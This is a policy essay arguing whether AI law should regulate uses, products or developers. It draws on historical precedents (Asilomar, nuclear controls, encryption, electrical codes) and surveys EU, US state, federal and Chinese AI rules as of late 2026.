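Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, dates from the early 1970s. Leading biologists feared that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a worldwide pause on certain experiments, and laboratories observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume research under restrictions. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these restrictions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set precautions according to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed facilities, and ruled out some experiments. The institutes relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did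 not happen.

These were development rules for research that had hurt nobody, and universities followed them to keep their grants. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community that agreed on the risk and kept to narrow technical questions. The later effort to restrain human embryo editing was harder because it involved ethics and many more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. Other researchers had known what he was doing and had not stopped him. He went to prison for three years.

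Asilomar is a weaker precedent for preventing diversion to weapons than for preventing accidents. Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, and one said that a politically divided world could still have "an undivided scientific community". Yet the Soviet government was then building up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Vermeer treats biological weapons separately and classes recombinant DNA as not dual-use, noting that this describes policy at the time of Asilomar. That classification makes the guidelines look more complete than they were, because they could restrain scientists who wanted to avoid accidents but could not stop a government that wanted a weapon.

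### When control at the source works

Four conditions seem to separate the controls that held from those that leaked.

| Controlled item | Scarce input? | Few suppliers? | Visible facilities? | Tolerable cost to honest users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material for nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, at first | Reactors yes, centrifuges much less | Yes |
| Explosive precursors | No | No | No | Yes, with exemptions |
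| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA research | Mainly the funding | Few laboratories at first | Yes | Yes, once the pause ended |

These are rough judgements, and four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The two "yes, at first" entries matter for AI because they show that a control can become less effective as a technology spreads. Cockpit doors needed only the last condition. They protect the target without restricting the supply of aircraft, much as fixing a software flaw protects a computer whether or not the attacker uses an AI model.

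### Chips, hosted models and released weights

The case for treating AI like nuclear material starts with hardware. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Several of the works Hatz reviews treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Others point out that chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find.

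Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that governments can control computing power but think most of the comparison with nuclear technology fails. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, so inspectors know what to look for. There is no similar dividing line between an AI model that helps a chemist design a drug and one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear activities can be separated, since some countries reprocess fuel for civilian reactors and India got plutonium for a bomb from a research reactor, but the distinction is still clearer than any available for AI.

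Chip controls may also weaken the way Kemp describes for centrifuges. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After four years, about 120 chips would be enough, too few for any export office to track. The burden on honest users is also disputed. Nvidia, the main chip designer, responded to early limits by designing chips for China that fell just below them. This complied with the rule as written, though Klyman and Piliero call it circumvention. The rule also gave Nvidia's Chinese customers a reason to look for local suppliers.

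A hosted model, which stays on its developer's computers while customers send it requests over the internet, is the easiest form of AI to control after release. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 when the US government invoked export controls. This control depends on nobody stealing the weights and on the developer monitoring what customers do, though a single request from a poisoner may look the same as one from a pharmacist.

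Openly released weights are much more like encryption, because anyone can copy them. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little more training. Vermeer warns policymakers to be wary of schemes that rely heavily on controlling the spread of software or weights, and thinks governments might face the same free-speech objections. But a capable programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading model still takes scarce chips and a lot of money. A government could therefore require the few developers who can do it to test their models before release. A rule that applied only in America would have the same weakness as the old encryption controls, because the best open weights now come from China and customers could download those instead.

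For models that are dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer suggests that researchers and public bodies agree on norms, as they did for genetic engineering. AI developers agree much less about the danger than the biologists did, and they ignored a public call for a pause in 2023. Klyman and Piliero propose that governments promise to limit how they use AI, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Within three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking that pledge. India's promise about peaceful purposes had a similar flaw, because it bound only the party that wanted to use the technology.

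## What do today's AI laws regulate: uses, models or companies?

No major AI law in force requires a company to get a government's permission before it trains a model, whereas American law requires a utility to get permission before it builds a reactor. Some AI laws apply to particular tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, some to particular products, such as companion chatbots, and some only to a few very large developers.

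Many of today's AI laws are hard to classify because what brings a company under a rule can differ from what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan's distinction between the two matters just as much for rules on use. A law might cover a program because employers use it to screen job applicants, but regulate how the program's maker chooses the training data. The table sorts the major provisions by what they mainly require, as of early December 2026.

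| Kind of rule | Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rule | EU AI Act: banned practices | Nine practices, such as social scoring | Eight since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| Use rule | Colorado's law on consequential decisions | AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home | Narrower replacement due in January 2027 |
| Operator rule | EU AI Act: staff training and human oversight | Firms that use AI | Training since February 2025, oversight from December 2027 |
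| Product rule | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Systems intended for listed uses or built into regulated products | From December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Product rule | California and New York chatbot laws | Companion chatbots | In force |
| Product rule | China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public | In force since August 2023 |
| Product and development rule | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers that release such models in the EU | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
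| Development and product rule | California's SB 1047 | Very large and expensive models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Company rule | California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with high revenue | Since January 2026 |
| Company rule | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | From January 2027 |
| Voluntary | US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability | In effect |

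### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission describes it as a set of risk-based rules on specific uses of AI. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, sees it as essentially a product safety law. Both descriptions are fair, since a system's intended use determines how strict the rules are, and most of the duties fall on whoever built it.

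The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Most of these bans are close to pure use rules, although they generally also cover selling a system for the banned purpose.

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A firm that uses AI breaks the ban only if it uses a system for that purpose. People acting privately fall outside the Act's definition of a deployer, so other laws must cover them. The ban requires more of makers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, forbids companies to sell a system meant to produce such material. It also forbids them to sell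 an ordinary image generator if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The first two are part of developing a model, though the preamble adds that the ban should not stop anyone from developing the technical capability.

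American federal law deals with intimate images later, when they are published. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It places no duty on a company that only makes the image generator.

The Act's high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need outside checks, such as medical devices. It also covers systems intended for listed sensitive uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring credit and evaluating evidence for the police. Before selling such a system, the provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must reduce its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. An independent assessor must check some systems.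 For the rest, providers assess their own compliance, much as American carmakers do.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to evaluate a system's risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as under its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to consider that busy recruiters may reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. The provider must remove such risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and use controls, instructions and training for those that remain. This resembles Judge Gibson's reasoning in *Larsen*, except that the duty applies before anyone is hurt.

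But the duty to consider misuse applies only to a system that is already high-risk, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant, even though Microsoft's terms forbid it. The employer might then count as having changed the system's purpose, which would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because companies may not realise they have become providers.

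The original developer must normally help such a company comply by supplying documents and technical access, and the 2026 amendments allow fines if it refuses. The developer has no such duty if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. It can therefore avoid a good deal of responsibility by prohibiting a use it can easily foresee, an approach similar to the one General Motors tried unsuccessfully in *Larsen*.

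General-purpose models don't have a single intended purpose, so the Act regulates them separately. Their developers must document each model for the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", for instance by making it easier to carry out a biological attack or by escaping human control. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The amount of training computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, but the Commission can designate a smaller model or exempt a larger one. For these models, Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately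 try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess systemic risks that may come from the model's development, as well as from its release or use.

This is as close as the Act comes to regulating development, and it falls well short of requiring a permit. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research, development and prototyping before release are exempt. A developer that releases a model in Europe must account for risks that arose while building it, but a developer that keeps a model for its own researchers mostly does not have to.

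### What the 2026 package changed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but the simplification package postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

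One main reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical specifications. The delay will leave more systems outside the rules for years, because most systems already lawfully on sale when the rules start won't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

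As a result, the Commission can now enforce the EU's rules on models, while most of the rules tied to particular uses do not yet apply. Regulating by use has been slow because somebody has to specify how much accuracy or human oversight is enough for many different kinds of system. The voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models was ready in July 2025. It was easier to produce than a formal standard, but it also concerns far fewer companies.

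The package also weakened the closest thing the Act has to an operator rule. Firms that build or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A stricter duty will start with the high-risk rules, which will require firms that use high-risk systems to put a suitably equipped person in charge of oversight.

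### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California came close to regulating AI development itself in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

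Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

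The second objection is close to Perault's argument for regulating use. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever people use them for. He seems to have objected less to regulating developers than to how much SB 1047 required of them.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, so it partly regulates companies. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

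The law sets no safety standard for models and requires no approval, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for companies of this size. But it covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU Act mostly leaves out. The largest developers must assess catastrophic risks from this use and send the state summaries of their findings.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment reported that the bill as passed would have required developers to disclose more and barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

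The Carnegie Endowment traces this emphasis on disclosure partly to the fight over SB 1047. California and New York now both require developers to disclose their safety practices and keep their own promises, but let them decide how safe a model has to be. This is reasonable if the main need is information, as Ball and Ramakrishnan think, but it is much weaker than the pressure test Congress required for steamboat boilers in 1852.

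### Colorado and the chatbot laws

Colorado's 2024 law defined its scope by use, covering AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Firms that used such systems had to assess their impact and tell the people affected. The law also required the companies that built the systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give their customers documentation.

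Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which argues against laws of this kind, quotes his warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". Legislators first postponed the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new version drops the impact assessments and the general duty of care. It keeps requirements to tell people when AI is helping to decide about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a human review.

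Colorado's use-based law has therefore faced more difficulties than SB 53, which took effect on schedule. One reason may be that a rule on hiring decisions affects thousands of employers, most of whom know little about AI, whereas only a few companies in the world earn enough and train large enough models to face SB 53's main duties.

Chatbot laws are mostly product rules. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have measures that stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to direct users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. These laws regulate some of what the finished chatbot must do, but not how a company trains its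 model. If they had applied to ChatGPT when Adam Raine was using it, his parents could have cited a specific legal duty as well as making a general claim of defective design.

### What most state bills address

The strongest evidence that American lawmakers prefer to regulate use comes from a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law and Economics. Roughly three-quarters of the bills covered what people and organisations do with AI systems once they exist. The rest put duties on developers about how they design, train or evaluate the core model. Some of the bills on use, like the fraud statute the researchers warn about, would still force developers to change their models.

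A larger problem is that the two groups, like Perault's contrast, leave no place for product rules. If a law required a chatbot to respond safely to talk of suicide, this method would presumably count it as a rule on use, although it restricts the company that makes the chatbot. The three-quarters figure therefore shows that few states are trying to control how companies train models, but it doesn't show that states leave developers alone.

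The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) also found few bills aimed at models. Of the 210 bills it examined that could affect private companies, only 2.9 per cent fell into its category for frontier and foundation models (broadly, large general-purpose ones), compared with 11.7 per cent for automated decisions and other high-risk AI, 9.6 per cent for employment and 3.8 per cent for chatbots. Interest in models and chatbots has since grown. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that at least a dozen states were considering bills on each.

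Bills are also a poor guide to enacted law. States enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). A count also gives every measure the same weight, even though a single law such as SB 53 applies to nearly every leading American developer.

The researchers conducted the survey to inform a dispute over preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. They suggest that Congress could take over rules on models and leave states free to punish fraud, impersonation and discrimination. Most state laws would then probably survive, but laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be at risk. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot law counts as a rule on models.

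So far, Congress has struggled to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, which led it to intervene in Colorado. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws. A bipartisan bill introduced in the House that month would require developers of large models to disclose how they train and test them. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft released in early June would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws.

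### A voluntary federal scheme

Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order selects models by measured ability rather than by training compute or revenue, but developers can't check for themselves whether their models qualify because the test is classified.

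Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share them with other trusted partners. The government can also help choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure that need time to fix their software. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the administration shortened this after the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

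The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Another part tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. As written, the order is close to what Perault recommends, because it punishes harmful use and seeks only voluntary cooperation from developers.

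Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

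Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, because no company that saw what happened to Anthropic can safely treat a request as voluntary. Conner adds that Congress has not explicitly authorized such a system and that the administration has refused to publish the framework it reportedly finished in August. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

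The administration can answer that no law required OpenAI to wait, and that a company may have its own reasons to cooperate when its model could help hackers. The Anthropic case also looks more like the grounding of the 737 MAX than like licensing, since the government took away models that people were already using. GPT-5.6 supports Conner's case better, because OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date but held back the general release until the government agreed. In practice, that is pre-market approval, even if it happened only because OpenAI consented.

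It is also a poor version of pre-market approval. An aircraft manufacturer knows which standards its design must meet and can challenge the FAA's decision in court. AI developers face an unpublished framework and a classified test, and a refusal might never become public. Conner worries that a president could use this secrecy to hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or to demand changes to a model's output on politics. He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of this.

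### China's rules on services

China mainly regulates AI when a company offers it to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for illegal content and set requirements for training data and labelling. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to people in China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of the algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company must satisfy the internet regulator before it launches a public chatbot, so China comes closer to pre-market approval than the EU or the United States does on paper. Much of this checking concerns political content, which makes it a doubtful model for safety regulation elsewhere. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety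 standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Depending on how the government drafts them, these standards could apply to training as well as to public services.

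## Does the history support regulating only the uses of AI?

Perault's claim about the past is only one of the arguments for regulating how people use AI. Other supporters rely on what a toolmaker can know about its customers, how easily software spreads, and what American law allows. Those arguments could hold even if Perault has the history wrong.

### What a toolmaker can know

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, separates technologies from applications. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng wants regulators to oversee applications, because the builder of a general-purpose technology can't control what others do with it.

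Ng's *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* applies this to fake product reviews. A real customer and a spammer may ask a model for the same review, so the model has no basis for refusing only the spammer. Ng praised the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for banning fake reviews in 2024 without pursuing the companies that build the models. The line between application and technology is harder to draw for products built on a model. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a feature for generating reviews, and in December 2025 it set aside the resulting order.

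Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, applies the argument to liability in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a word processor, who can't ensure that nobody uses the product to do harm. He thinks that if the law made developers liable for such harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose tools. He would regulate AI in high-risk areas such as health care and criminal justice.

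The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email may ask the reader to open an attachment before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do, and only the attachment is malicious. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to operate at the point of attack, as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites do.

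They limit the claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also want whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They want outside groups to lead the testing, because a developer that finds its model is good at hacking may have no way to prevent that use, and so has a reason not to look. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

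The essay's evidence on hacking is also dated. It cites a finding by its authors and colleagues, from two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws.

They are right that testing a model in isolation can't establish that every use of it will be safe, but that doesn't mean the law should bind only users. Road safety depends on the driver, the speed and the weather, yet governments still set standards for seat belts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to certifying models before release because no regulator could foresee every task, or tools that don't exist yet. It proposes evaluating models continuously in real use and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine, but drivers and doctors also need a licence before they start.

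Ng's position also differs from Perault's more than their slogans suggest. In a written statement to a Senate forum on AI, Ng listed outcomes that regulation should ensure, including safe medical devices, safe self-driving cars and underwriting software that doesn't discriminate. Rules to ensure these would apply mostly to manufacturers. Ng doesn't want to regulate the underlying technology, but accepts the product rules that Perault's contrast leaves out.

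### Copying, free speech and small firms

John deVadoss raised two practical objections to licensing AI models in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026. He argued that anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, and that American speech law limits what the government may license.

The first objection holds for models whose weights are public, as the history of encryption suggests. But copying also makes use rules harder to enforce, because the police may never find an anonymous user who runs a copy at home or abroad. A government that can't control a model once it is released has more reason to act earlier.

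The second objection also draws on encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code does. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers read code to learn each other's ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not its maker's speech and deserve only the lesser protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening.

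Rules on the use of AI can also conflict with the First Amendment. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it probably violated the amendment. A ban on publishing certain content restricts speech more directly than a duty to test a model or secure its weights. Speech law therefore seriously constrains licensing, but it doesn't consistently favour regulating use.

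In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues more broadly that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries but can't restrain its development worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can visit factories and count materials, but a training run on rented computers, he writes, looks from outside like the computing for a weather forecast. Countries also tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome, and limits on AI would mean giving up better medicine as well as military power.

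Koonin goes too far in writing that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". That might be enough to build a modest model, but the leading models need thousands of scarce chips. His point about other countries is stronger, but it applies more to an international ban than to a national safety rule. The United States certifies airliners without controlling how every other country builds them. Koonin also wants frontier developers in the United States to record their models' capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body, which could require them to reduce risks. This would regulate developers, and it goes beyond what SB 53 requires.

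Perault worries most about start-ups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small firm's budget. A $2 million compliance bill would use up 20 per cent of a $10 million budget but 0.02 per cent of a $10 billion one. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. Perault also argues that rules on models don't protect consumers directly. He would rather give prosecutors the money and technical training to enforce existing laws on fraud and civil rights, which contain no exception for AI. Better enforcement would be useful under any system, but enforcement mostly happens after somebody has been hurt.

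### Hammers, computers and internet protocols

Perault is right that no special statute governs hammers, and that a court would punish someone who committed an assault with a hammer, not its manufacturer. But the law regulates hammer-makers in other ways. In 1969 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $50,000 award against the manufacturer and the seller of a claw hammer after a chip broke off and blinded a farmer in one eye. In 2023 Stanley Black & Decker recalled about 2.2 million sledgehammers because their heads could come loose. Hammers need little more regulation than this, because the danger is obvious and one person can do only limited damage with one.

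Several laws govern parts of how firms build computers, though no single law governs the whole process. Since the early 1980s, personal computers sold in the United States have had to meet federal limits on radio interference. Tandy dropped its popular TRS-80 Model I in 1981 because the machine didn't meet them. In 2021 Dell stopped shipping some gaming computers to California and several other states whose rules limited how much power a computer could draw. These rules constrain how a company makes a computer, although they have nothing to do with computer crime.

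Internet protocols are Perault's best example. No regulator approved TCP/IP, the set of rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet, and the freedom to build on it without permission surely helped the internet grow. But the Defense Department paid for much of the work on TCP/IP and in 1983 made it compulsory on its own research network. Perault cites the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992 as a law that promoted the internet without burdening its protocols. In that law, Congress loosened a rule on use, which had largely reserved the National Science Foundation's network for research and education.

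Protocols are also a poor match for AI models, because a protocol is a published format for exchanging data and can't write a virus or advise a patient as a model can. Leaving the protocols alone caused problems too. The original email protocol had no way to verify a sender, which made spam and phishing easier, and engineers have spent decades adding checks.

In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that governments should regulate the effects of a technology and not the technology itself. He writes that the United States regulated effects of the railways, such as rates and worker safety, but not the tracks and switches. He is wrong about the railways. In 1893 Congress required trains to have power brakes and automatic couplers, because workers were losing their hands or being killed while joining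 wagons manually. Federal safety standards have covered tracks and switches since 1971.

The couplers also show why Wheeler's principle doesn't settle whom to regulate. Congress was concerned about an effect, injuries to workers, and responded by dictating equipment. In any case, Wheeler doesn't want to leave developers to regulate themselves. In *The empty national AI policy framework* he writes that "power does not regulate itself" and wants democratic institutions to write the rules. In September he published *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), and the next month, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he criticised an accord that let AI companies define their own oversight.

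### Who regulated electricity?

Electricity is a better comparison, since it powers almost everything and its supplier can't know what each customer will plug in. In The Spectator's essay on AI regulation, a hypothetical government in 1900 creates a Department of Electricity to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. The department would have failed. Governments instead put wiring rules in building codes and rules on toasters in product safety law.

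Fire insurers started much of the regulation of electrical safety. New York's insurers issued wiring rules in 1881, and a national code followed in 1897. States and cities later adopted that code as law. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded, tested switches and sockets and published a list of approved devices. Insurers charged less to cover buildings that used these devices and followed the code.

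The code protects people from their own mistakes without regulating how they use electricity. The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so 30 amps produces four times as much heat as 15. For the thinnest copper wire normally used in American house circuits, the modern code generally requires a circuit breaker of no more than 15 amps. A householder who plugs in too many heaters does nothing illegal, but the breaker cuts the power before the wire gets hot enough to start a fire.

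Power companies are regulated separately. In 1907, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate them, and other states followed. These commissions control prices and service, and in many states a company must get approval before building a power station.

Very little of this is regulation of use. The wiring code and the appliance standards are product rules, an electrician's licence is an operator rule, and utility law regulates a particular kind of company. The requirement to get permission to build a power station comes close to a development rule. Congress has even regulated electric motors, Ng's own example, through a 1992 law that set minimum efficiency standards for many general-purpose motors, whatever machines they end up in.

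The Spectator's essay argues well against having one agency regulate everything electrical, but that argument is about how to divide the work among regulators. Governments can regulate sector by sector and still place most of the duties on manufacturers. The essay doesn't claim otherwise. It also criticises American policy towards the early internet as too lenient, partly because officials let Uber flout taxi licensing laws on the theory that it was a technology company.

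### Which part of the claim survives?

The rules for the more dangerous technologies contradict Perault's generalisation. Carmakers must build each new car to federal safety standards. The government must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. An American utility needs federal permission to build a reactor. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before testing a new medicine on people.

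Governments have therefore regulated how technologies are made, but the history supports two narrower claims. Governments seldom restrict research itself, except for experiments that could themselves hurt people, such as running a reactor or testing a drug on patients. They also often regulate general-purpose inputs, such as electricity, separately in each sector that uses them.

These claims support some of what a16z wants. They count against a single licence for all AI research and in favour of letting medical regulators handle AI in medical devices. They give less support to exempting developers. OpenAI builds a model and also sells it to the public as ChatGPT, so it resembles an appliance manufacturer as well as a power company. Regulating by sector works only where a sector has a regulator, and it is not obvious which regulator covers a teenager confiding in a general-purpose chatbot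 at home.

The choice of examples affects the conclusions on both sides. Perault picked tools that mostly do limited harm at a time and whose dangers users largely understand. Steamboats, airliners and reactors could kill many people who had no control over them, so a list of such technologies will show heavy regulation of manufacturers. The examples suggest that governments regulate makers more strictly when one failure can do great harm or when buyers can't judge the risk. Which group AI belongs in depends on evidence about AI, and a program that sorts photographs may belong in a different group from a frontier model.

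### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use rules can be much more burdensome than development rules, though supporters of use rules usually present them as the lighter option. Their reason is that a technology has far more users than developers. Suppose a developer could assess a model's risks for $5 million. If the law instead made 10,000 of its customers spend $20,000 each on their own assessments, the total would be $200 million, and the customers would know less about the model than the developer does.

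Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025. Like Colorado's 2024 law, it covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, such as whom to hire. Businesses using such a system would have had to assess its impact every year and after any major change. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan to post it. The same might apply if it used a chatbot to help draft the job description. They think new technologies spread best when many people are free to experiment, and they fear that such paperwork would push decisions about AI up to senior managers.

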